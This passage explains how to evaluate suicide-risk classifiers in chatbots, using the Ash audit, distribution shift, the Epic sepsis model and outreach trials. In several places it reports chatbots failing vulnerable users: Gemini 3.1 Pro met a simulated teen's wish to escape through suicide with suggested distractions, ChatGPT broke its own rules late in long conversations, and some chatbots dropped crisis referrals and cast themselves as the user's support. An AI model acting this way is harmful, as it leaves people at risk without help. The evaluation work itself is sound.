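Wei and colleagues recommend *stratified sampling* to reduce the number of texts people must label. A second model scores every unflagged text, and the company sorts the texts into groups by score. People label a few texts from each group, then more from the groups with the most mixed results. The company then weights each group's results by the group's size. A poor second model saves less work but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label. In six Reddit forums, stratified sampling cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In a simulation in *An AI-powered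 Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), labelling 60 texts from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

Sampling with a second model helps less when a company has to guarantee a minimum sensitivity. Suppose the model puts 360 of the 396 misses into a group of 20,000 suspicious conversations and leaves 36 among the other 970,000. Clinicians read 2,500 from each group. They find about 45 misses in the suspicious group, which gives a fairly steady estimate. They will probably find none in the other group, but the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.12% for the rate there, or 1,164 misses. The sensitivity could therefore be as low as 77%, about the same lower limit as from reading 5,000 random unflagged conversations.

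Stratified sampling helps improve an estimate or compare two versions of a classifier. To rule out a large number of misses among conversations that no model flags as suspicious, people have to read many of those conversations.

### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues looked for misses in a live product, Ash, using conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash's classifier combines a fast model meant to catch as many cases as possible with a slower language model that filters out false alarms. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third decided the 11 cases where they disagreed.

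| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Marked by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Not flagged, so sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as missed cases | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources anyway | 42 | 35 |
| End-to-end failures | 3 | 0 |

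The drop from three failures to none is weak evidence that Ash improved. The psychologists received fewer doubtful conversations in December because the judge applied a stricter rule, which could explain the drop. Chance could also explain it, since three failures that fall at random into two equal batches have a one-in-eight chance of all landing in the first.

The audit doesn't establish the classifier's sensitivity, because the psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 true cases among the conversations the judge flagged, or 85%. If only half were, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%.

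The judge's instructions also affect what counts as a miss. Under them, the judge should usually not mark a user who has passive thoughts of death but denies any intention to act and is seeking help. They also exclude urges to self-harm that the user is resisting with coping strategies. Suicidal ideation normally includes passive thoughts, so the audit provides little evidence of how often Ash's classifier misses them. The instructions also state at one point that the classifier had not flagged the conversation, although the judge read flagged conversations too. That could have made the judge more likely to consider a conversation harmless.

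### Choosing the denominator

The study's main end-to-end failure rate is 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge marked. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. A conversation without risk can't be a failure, so each false alarm by the judge makes the rate look lower. If marking a conversation had required three positive verdicts in both batches, the judge would have marked 482, and the same three failures would have given a rate of 0.62%.

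The other two denominators give rates that measure different things. Three of 20,000, or 0.015%, estimates how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. This rate would fall if more people without suicidal thoughts joined the service. Three of 80, or 3.8%, measures how often the chatbot fails to give crisis resources when the classifier has missed a case, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%.

The share of at-risk cases in which the user gets no help from either system is the number of those cases divided by all true cases, which are the 80 misses plus however many of the 456 flagged conversations were real. That share would be 0.56% if all the flagged conversations were real and about 1% if half were, before counting any cases the judge overlooked.

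Readers can easily mistake 0.38% for that rate. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Insel describes the 800 as high-risk conversations, of which the classifier missed three, and calls the data reassuring. But he adds that the figure is a lower bound because the judge may have missed cases.

### What an end-to-end failure measures

An end-to-end failure rate measures something that matters to users, because a person in danger doesn't care which part of the software offers a helpline number. It also takes into account the protection that a second layer adds.

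The measure depends on what counts as help. In one of the three failures, the user's last message was only the letters "SH", which the psychologists thought probably referred to self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without giving a number, and the user later left a comment thanking it. Stamatis and colleagues reasonably call these edge cases. By the same standard, though, some of Ash's replies in the 77 missed cases where it did give a hotline number may have been poor.

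A low end-to-end failure rate can also hide a weak classifier. If the classifier misses 50% of true cases and the chatbot catches 96% of those misses, the end-to-end failure rate is only 2%. If an update reduced the chatbot's catch rate to 80%, the failure rate would rise to 10% with no change to the classifier. A company should therefore publish the miss rate of each layer as well as the combined rate.

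A good reply from the chatbot can't make up for every kind of classifier miss. If a flag is supposed to alert a parent or bring in a human reviewer, a hotline number in the reply doesn't replace it, and all 80 missed cases would have been failures.

### What the blinded sample can rule out

Stamatis and colleagues report that no suicidal user went without crisis resources. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked when they report no cases. In this study, the psychologists could confirm a failure only in a conversation the judge had marked, so the result depends on the judge's sensitivity.

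The blinded sample of 600 conversations is a weak check on the judge's sensitivity. The judge caught all six true cases in it, but six cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity as low as 54%.

The same data sound more impressive when misses are reported as a share of unmarked conversations instead of true cases. None of the 589 conversations the judge left unmarked was a true case, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.5% of unmarked conversations are missed cases. But only about 1% of all conversations are true cases, so the judge could still be missing about half of them.

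Across both batches, the judge left 19,200 conversations unmarked. If 0.5% of those were true cases, the main review would have excluded nearly 100. Ash's classifier or chatbot would probably have responded to many of them, but we can't tell from the audit how many. Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound because the psychologists reviewed only a selected subset of conversations.

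Even so, the audit is better designed than any of the large companies' published evaluations of their detection systems. Stamatis and colleagues searched for misses among real conversations that the classifier had not flagged, had psychologists confirm them, and tested the judge on a random sample. They also published the counts at each stage, so readers can calculate the failure rate with a different denominator.

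Two additions would let the study measure the classifier. Psychologists could read a random sample of the 456 conversations they skipped to estimate how many of those flags were correct. They could also enlarge the blinded sample from 600 conversations to about 6,000 and score both the classifier and the judge on it. At a base rate of 1%, the larger sample would contain about 60 true cases, enough to show a sensitivity of at least 95% if the classifier missed none of them.

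## Whether results carry over to real conversations

Even with 6,000 blinded readings, the Ash audit would measure the classifier only on Ash users who agreed to share their data, in the two months the researchers sampled. A company that relies on such a result for another product, another language or the following year assumes that its users write in much the same way. Applying most published evidence to chatbot conversations requires a bigger assumption, because the evidence comes from text that wasn't written to a chatbot.

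### From questionnaires to chat logs

People describe distress differently depending on where they write. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 10,003 prompts, mostly from Singaporean sources, and defined how people write in four settings. A forum post tells a story to strangers in two to four paragraphs. An opening message to a support chatbot is short and may be guarded, a search query is short and direct, and an answer on an intake form lists symptoms.

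The same comparison works for the kinds of text that researchers use to test risk software:

| Text | Who writes it, and why | Length | Share of true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | a patient, because staff asked | one word or a tap | 4% to 23% in the ASQ studies |
| Clinical notes | a clinician, for colleagues | a few lines to several pages | depends on the clinic |
| Crisis-line chats | someone seeking help, to a counsellor | many short messages | about 20% at krisenchat |
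| Reddit posts | a forum member, to strangers | a few paragraphs | depends on which forums researchers choose |
| Simulated conversations | a language model playing a user | set by the designer | set by the designer, often half |
| Real chatbot conversations | anyone, usually about something else | one line to hundreds of messages | about 1% on Ash, 0.15% of weekly users on ChatGPT |

Clinical notes, crisis-line conversations and Reddit posts come with clues that a chatbot's classifier usually doesn't have. A clinical note records a clinician's interpretation of a patient's answers. Software trained on notes learns phrases such as "denies SI" (suicidal ideation), which hardly any user would type. People who contact a crisis line use their own words, but they have come to talk about their distress and a counsellor is asking about it. Reddit users write without anyone asking them questions,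 but posting in a forum about suicide already tells readers the subject.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The text, the base rate or the meaning of a phrase can differ.

People may write differently in real conversations than in the test data, even when their words mean the same thing. A classifier tested on long Reddit posts may do badly on a single line that a user types between two questions about a spreadsheet, because it was trained on few texts like that.

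*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shift in the base rate. The researchers built a list of suicide-related terms and tested it on two groups of young people. Among teenagers at high risk, 0.44% of entries were about suicide, and the list had an F1 of 0.68. In a younger group at lower risk, 0.06% were, and F1 was 0.40.

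The lower base rate can explain that whole drop. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the first group, it would have cut the PPV from 57% to about 16% and F1 to about 0.27. The list did somewhat better than that, though the second group's result is based on only 34 true entries.

Meaning shifts when the same words become stronger or weaker evidence of the risk state. Machine-learning researchers call this *concept shift*. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, found that use of the word "suicide" jumped in August 2019 because people were discussing Jeffrey Epstein's death. Software that counted the word would have wrongly indicated a mental-health crisis.

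If only the base rate changes, a company can recalculate the PPV with Bayes' rule. A change in the text or its meaning can alter sensitivity and specificity too, and the company has to label new conversations to measure the effect.

### Clear cases and mild ones

Sensitivity also depends on how severe the true cases are. Tests built on clear cases overstate how well a classifier finds mild ones, which medical researchers call a *spectrum effect*. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of users who describe a plan and 50% of users with passive thoughts of death:

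| | Test set | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a plan | 80 | 20 |
| Users with passive thoughts | 20 | 80 |
| True cases flagged | 86 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 59% |

Both columns have the same classifier and the same number of true cases. A company can avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity separately for each severity level.

Non-cases have a spectrum too, which probably explains why the Verily filter's specificity fell on human-written prompts.

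Hanson's warning that language models miss passive statements concerns the mild end of this range. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found a similar weakness in the open-source model OLMo-2-32b, which often failed to acknowledge the risk factors users expressed. Its performance also depended on which risk factors they mentioned. The study tested only this model, which is now old, and evaluated its replies rather than its ability to detect risk.

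### Losses between social-media datasets

Researchers measured how well classifiers carry over to new settings well before chatbots were common. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression and found that they performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate a classifier's performance.

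The loss can be large even within one platform. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on Reddit users, counting members of a depression forum as depressed. They then tested it on two other sets of Reddit users, who counted as depressed if they had reported a diagnosis. A second model could use only scores for the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9.

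| Test set | BERT: AUC | BERT: F1 | Symptom model: AUC | Symptom model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Self-reported diagnoses, small set | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported diagnoses, large set | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Differences in base rate can't explain much of the drop in F1, because between 8% and 13% of users counted as depressed in all three datasets. BERT had probably learned shortcuts, such as relying on the topics people discuss in a depression forum. On the small set it still ranked depressed users above others fairly well, so much of the drop in F1 must come from a threshold that no longer suited the data. A developer who looked only at results on the original dataset would have chosen BERT, which did worse on the other two.

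Models do not always perform measurably worse on a kind of text they weren't trained on. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022), a model trained on Facebook posts predicted people's self-reported depression with a correlation of 0.25 on Facebook and 0.15 on private text messages. A model trained on text messages did better on Facebook (0.32) than on text messages (0.09). None of these differences was statistically significant, but with correlations this low, the study could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

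A current language model that works from written instructions wasn't trained to detect depression on posts from a single forum, so it may transfer better than BERT did. But its developers still choose the instructions and the threshold using a set of examples, and those choices may not suit other data.

### Simulated users

Simulated conversations are useful before launch, when a company has no real ones. They can also include dangerous situations that would take years to collect, and nobody has to read a stranger's chats. But the designer decides how often simulated users are at risk and how plainly they express it, so the sensitivity measured on them depends on the designer's guesses.

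Stamatis and colleagues note that simulated users can be unrealistically agreeable. Tests with fixed prompts can also become too easy. On one set of plainly unsafe requests, every chatbot they tested responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time, so the test could no longer tell a good system from a better one. (They ran these tests on the chatbots alone, without Ash's classifier, so the scores can't be compared with the classifier's misses in the audit.)

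Rewriting real posts as chat messages keeps the content closer to what people actually write, but it can change how serious a message is. Tan and colleagues had language models turn forum posts into chat messages, search queries and form answers. They used only models that preserved severity at least 95% of the time, according to an automated judge. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 10% had changed the severity, by exaggerating vague distress or playing down a crisis. If these rewrites keep the original posts' severity labels, a classifier could be marked wrong for rating them correctly.

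A company with both simulated and real conversations can check its simulator directly. If the classifier catches 95% of simulated cases but only 70% of the real cases that clinicians find in random samples, the simulated cases are too easy to detect.

### Indirect language and long conversations

One user of the chatbot Ash invented private symbols for self-harm, which no test set could have contained. Ash's risk classifier missed them, even though its developers had trained it on real usage data. The chatbot probably interpreted them correctly because its input included the user's explanation. A classifier that scores each message separately can't use an explanation given in another message, however good its training data are.

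The way users spread their signs of distress over a conversation also matters. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports an earlier experiment that gave three AI assistants the same user messages in three forms:

| How the assistants received the messages | Responses with an appropriate intervention |
|---|---|
| each message separately | 41.7% |
| all in one prompt | 87.5% |
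| as a five-turn conversation | 50.0% |

By the fifth turn, the assistants had received everything in the single prompt, yet they intervened far less often. The sample may have been small, since these percentages would fit 24 conversations in each form. With samples that small, the gap between 42% and 50% could be due to chance, but the gap between 50% and 87.5% probably isn't.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested four chatbots with the same opening disclosure from a simulated teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. Later in its conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without referring her to help.

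Some cases become recognisable only late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of Chinese group chats, then on the whole chats. The models recognised harmless chats after reading 30%, but they recognised most suicide attempts, the highest level of risk, only after reading most of the conversation. A test that uses only opening messages would miss this weakness, and a banner that has to appear early would miss most of these attempts.

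OpenAI has acknowledged a problem with ChatGPT's replies in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT can first point a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be for this to happen, or how often it does. Separately, it said that the classifier that blocks harmful content sometimes underestimates how severe the content is.

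A chatbot becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, but a classifier that reads only the latest messages may not, which is a good reason to run one independently of the chatbot. However, such a classifier can't use what the user said earlier, so a company should report sensitivity separately for short and long conversations and state how much of the conversation the classifier reads.

The effect of length may also vary with the risk state. In simulated conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots' replies became more concerning over successive turns, and did so faster with users who had mania or psychosis than with depressed users. A test of long conversations about suicide therefore doesn't cover psychosis.

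### Languages and dialects

Software has had much more English to learn from than most other languages. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes that high-quality clinical data are common in English and rare in many other languages, and cites studies in which models did clearly worse in languages such as Bengali. As recently as February 2026, *Large Language Models for Mental Health* described itself as the first evaluation of leading language models on mental-health datasets in several languages other than English.

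A long list of supported languages is weak evidence that a classifier works in all of them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), two recent moderation models cover 17 and 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated English. Translated examples preserve the way English speakers express despair, so they don't teach the model idioms that exist only in Bengali.

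Translating in the other direction, into English, may work better. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on calls in Levantine Arabic and found that classification could remain about as accurate after translation into English, though the study recommends validation on other data. One multilingual model reached 100% sensitivity, but only by labelling every call as at risk.

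English spoken outside the United States needs its own tests too. Ten mental-health professionals in Singapore helped Tan and colleagues define their labels, because local expressions and references can hide distress from an outsider. Even local professionals often disagreed. When the researchers scored the same replies from GPT 5.6 Terra against standards modelled on three different peer-support workers, the pass rate ranged from 65% to 90% depending on the standard, partly because some standards required more of a reply than others.

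An overall result can hide a failure in a small group. If 90% of true cases are in English and a classifier catches 90% of those but only 50% of those in other languages, its overall sensitivity is 86%. A random sample won't reveal the difference. If 2% of a chatbot's conversations are in Bengali, a random sample of 40,000 would contain about 800 of them, and at a base rate of 0.15%, only about one would be a true case. The company has to sample each language separately or admit that it hasn't tested the smaller ones.

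### Teenagers, jokes and fiction

Teenagers' everyday typing is full of slang, abbreviations and dark jokes. Bloom and colleagues compared their word list with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, on entries from the high-risk teenagers' phones. Both caught 86% of the entries about suicide, but only 36% of the model's flags were correct, compared with 57% of the word list's. Lists that other researchers had made for crisis lines and online therapy did worse than either. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows that a language model isn't automatically more accurate than a word list made for the people whose writing it checks.

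The researchers then read all 8,247 entries that their list had flagged in one group of teenagers. Only 53% were about suicide or self-harm. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% seriously expressed the writer's own active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rest included passive thoughts, memories, insults, worries about friends and reassurances that the writer was safe. The list's PPV is therefore about 53% for mentions of suicide or self-harm and roughly 8% for active, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour by the writer.

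Similar errors appear in adults' writing. When Nguyen and colleagues searched Reddit for phrases that describe symptoms, the most common false alarms were cheerful posts, hypothetical statements, negations and descriptions of someone else. A test set needs examples of each. If every mention of suicide in the set is a true case, the results can't show whether the classifier can tell a worried friend from a suicidal user.

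A flag on a novelist's draft is a false alarm only if the classifier is meant to find people at risk. Role-play and jokes are harder to label, because some people voice their own feelings through a character and some joke because it is easier than asking for help.

The amount of fiction also changes specificity from one product to another. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless dark fiction and 0.1% of other harmless conversations, and catches 80% of true cases at a base rate of 0.15%:

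| | General assistant | Role-play app |
|---|---|---|
| Dark fiction, as a share of harmless conversations | 0.5% | 5% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| PPV | 38% | 10% |

A role-play company that bought this classifier based on the first column would get more than five times as many false alarms as it expected.

### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used medical warning system performed much worse than its developer had claimed when outside researchers tested it. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in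 Epic's fact sheet. At the score threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

Part of the gap came from the labels. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria as well as billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called Epic's definition imprecise but said the company's own analysis wasn't wrong.

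The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers gave the model only data from before any tests or treatment, it did no better than chance.

A chatbot's classifier could make the same mistake if it reads the chatbot's replies. It might learn to flag conversations where the chatbot has already offered a hotline number. It would then look accurate in tests but miss the users the chatbot had missed. Ash's classifier avoids this because it reads only what the user writes. A company whose classifier reads both sides should test it again with the chatbot's replies removed.

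Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital would have been very weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

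| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and its AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic itself had measured. But the thresholds didn't carry over. If the Michigan hospital had used Cleveland's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients.

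The high AUC in Cleveland may partly be a spectrum effect. The median visit without sepsis lasted only two or three hours there, compared with about 17 hours in Michigan, and patients who go home that quickly are probably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. The same advice applies to a company that licenses a risk classifier for its chatbot.

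### Change over time

An unchanged classifier can stop working when the chatbot it is used with changes. A new model that asks users how they are feeling will get plainer answers, which are easier to classify, while one that quickly changes the subject will get answers that are harder to classify. OpenAI tested its safety summaries with several models so that the summaries would keep working as its models change.

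Users who have seen a crisis banner several times learn roughly what triggers it, and may write more carefully or stop mentioning the subject. A company can check for this by comparing the classifier's sensitivity between users who have seen the banner before and those who haven't.

News and crises can change what words mean faster than a company can collect new labels. Harrigian and Dredze found that people used "panic" and "isolated" more often in early 2020 mainly because they were writing about the pandemic. One classifier estimated that depression on Reddit had risen by more than 50%, while another team's analysis of three support forums suggested the opposite. In Harrigian and Dredze's experiments, models that scored almost equally well on old data gave different estimates for the new period, depending on whether they relied on a few words whose meaning had shifted, so good results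 on old data couldn't show which estimate to trust.

Harrigian and Dredze tested a way to find such words without labels. For each word, software lists the k words that appear in the most similar contexts, once for each period:

stability = number of words on both lists / k

If 150 of the 500 words closest to "panic" are the same in both years, the word's stability is 0.3. A company could calculate stability for the words in its chats every month and have people check how the classifier treats the least stable ones. The measure can't detect a change in how often users disclose anything.

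### Monitoring and revalidation

The number of flags is the easiest thing to monitor, and a sudden change in it is a reason to investigate. But a steady number is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the classifier can raise more false alarms while catching fewer true cases. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 conversations a week, 500 of them correctly. Then, in the same week, a news story adds 200 false alarms and a chatbot update causes the classifier to miss 200 more true cases. It still flags 1,000 conversations, but its PPV has fallen from 50% to 30%.

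The company runs each new version on a fixed set of labelled conversations before release to check whether the software update has broken something. Because the conversations never change, good results can't show that the classifier still works for current users, and developers who keep tuning against the same set will eventually fit the classifier to it. Only new random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations can measure a change in the users.

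A retrained classifier is a new instrument, like a reworded questionnaire. The old sensitivity figure no longer applies, and neither does the old threshold, because a score of 0.5 may mean something different after retraining. The four health systems in the Epic study provide a good example of how to switch versions. They used the new version for alerts and kept the old one running silently on the same patients, so the two could be compared directly.

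A chatbot company can do this before the switch, with the new version running silently. To compare the two, clinicians need to read only the conversations that one version flags and the other doesn't:

| | Conversations | True cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the new version | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged only by the old version | 800 | 100 | 700 |

The new version finds 100 more true cases and raises 100 more false alarms. Conversations that both versions flag or both miss affect the two equally, so they can't change these differences. They do affect each version's sensitivity, so estimating it still requires a random sample of conversations that neither version flagged.

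A company should measure sensitivity again after it changes the classifier, the threshold or the chatbot's model, and before it relies on the classifier in a new language or for a younger age group. It should also check regularly when nothing obvious has changed. To have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 true cases from each period. Finding that many takes about 133,000 random conversations per period at a base rate of 0.15%, or 20,000 for a mental-health app with a base rate of 1%. A company that reads a few thousand conversations every quarter will notice only if its classifier fails almost completely.

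## Whether flagging a user helps

A risk classifier could stay accurate in every language, age group and month without making any user safer. A correct flag helps only if the company responds to it, the user accepts the help offered, and that help works.

Suppose 100 users are at risk and a classifier flags 80 of them. All 80 see a helpline link, 20% of them use it, and the call makes a lasting difference to a quarter of those who do. The classifier has then helped four people. Raising its sensitivity to 90% would bring that to 4.5, while raising uptake to 30% would bring it to six. These numbers are invented, but researchers have studied each step somewhere:

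| Step | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|
| Response to the flag | scripted conversations with chatbots; outreach records at Veterans Affairs |
| Uptake by the user | trials on a peer-support app and a helpline's website |
| Change in suicidal behaviour | hospitals and clinics, where a flag leads to contact with staff |

### Screening with and without follow-up

The ED-SAFE study (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*) tested screening in eight US emergency departments. It followed 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit. Each department first treated patients as usual, then screened everyone for suicide risk. In the last phase, it added a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan for the patient to fill in, and up to seven phone calls over the following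 year.

| | Usual care | Screening | Screening and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 497 | 377 | 502 |
| Attempted suicide within a year | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| Rate of attempts compared with usual care (95% CI) | | 1.00 (0.71–1.41) | 0.72 (0.52–1.00) |

Screening alone made no measurable difference to these patients. With the follow-up, about one patient in 20 avoided an attempt.

The screening study can't show whether screening helped patients whose suicidal thoughts staff would otherwise have missed. Researchers found participants through their medical records, so patients whom staff overlooked in this way during the usual-care phase never entered the study. The researchers also didn't randomise patients, so other changes between 2010 and 2013 may explain part of the drop in attempts.

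The phone calls probably accounted for most of the benefit. About 61% of patients in the last phase completed at least one call, and half of those completed six or more. But doctors documented the standard second assessment for only 17 patients, and only 37% of the patients who took the first call said they had received a written safety plan. A crisis banner is very different from six calls with a psychologist. Even hospitals find the programme hard to keep up without research support, according to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*.

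### What happened to veterans flagged by an algorithm

REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is closer to a chatbot's classifier because software does the flagging. Every month an algorithm scores patients' health records and flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest risk. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and tries to contact the patient.

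*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians reached 32% of flagged patients at the start of the programme in 2017 and 61% by the end of 2018.

The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after a flag than in the six months before. But when McCarthy and colleagues ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the share among the patients it picked out also fell, by 7 points. Patients enter the highest-risk group when they are at their worst, and many then improve anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

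McCarthy and colleagues therefore also looked at patients just below the cut-off, who were not in the programme:

| Change in share of patients with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The extra drop of 2 points is the estimated effect of the programme. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A chatbot company that compared flagged users before and after showing them a banner would find an improvement even if the banner did nothing, because people write about suicide when they feel worst and tend to feel better later.

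The REACH VET programme has not measurably reduced deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) found a relative risk of suicide of 0.92 over two years, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.24. That range runs from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. They estimate that a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

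A small effect of the programme on overall deaths would be unsurprising. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports that the model misses 98.1% of suicide deaths among the department's patients, so even a perfect intervention for the people it flags would prevent very few of those deaths.

### A light-touch offer that may have done harm

Another trial tested outreach that a technology company could more easily copy. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) covered 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. Researchers randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of help with arranging and keeping up treatment, or an offer of online training in skills for coping with distress, with a coach who sent reminders. Both offers came mainly through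 online messages.

Over 18 months, 3.1% of patients in usual care harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.3% of those offered help with treatment and 3.9% of those offered the training. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) calls the higher risk with the training statistically significant. If the training caused the increase, it led to about one extra case of self-harm for every 125 people offered it.

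This doesn't show that a helpline banner is harmful, since the training was a different kind of help. But the training was inexpensive, optional and based on a treatment that works in clinics, and many people would have assumed that offering it couldn't hurt.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on preventive care, has not found enough evidence to judge whether screening for suicide risk does more good than harm. In its current position on adults, *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), the task force gives this screening an "I statement", the grade for insufficient evidence. It reached the same conclusion about children and adolescents. This isn't advice against screening. The task force does recommend screening adults and teenagers for depression, because it found evidence that doing so has a moderate net benefit.

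Both statements concern primary care patients without recognised signs of risk, while a classifier responds to what a user has written. A company can still learn from the task force's method, which covers the benefits and harms of screening as well as its accuracy.

### What chatbots do after they recognise a crisis

Chatbots now almost always suggest outside help when a user plainly mentions suicide. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and 99.7% of the first replies contained a referral. The simulated user kept declining with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

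The chatbots differed enormously once the user had declined. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The table shows how often four of the chatbots did certain things in their replies to a refusal:

| | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
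| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash would rank first on a test that counted referrals but last on one that counted questions about safety, because it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which response to a refusal best leads people to seek help. They suggest borrowing from programmes that teach ordinary people to ask what is stopping a suicidal person from getting help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked this.

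In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version dropped the referral sooner. Chatbots that dropped it sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. The study tested the models without the companies' apps, so it did not cover any separate banner, such as the one on Claude.ai.

TIME's coverage of another study seems to contradict the 99.7%. Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *DistressBench*, a study released that month by the AI company Scale AI. They tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that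 the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service.

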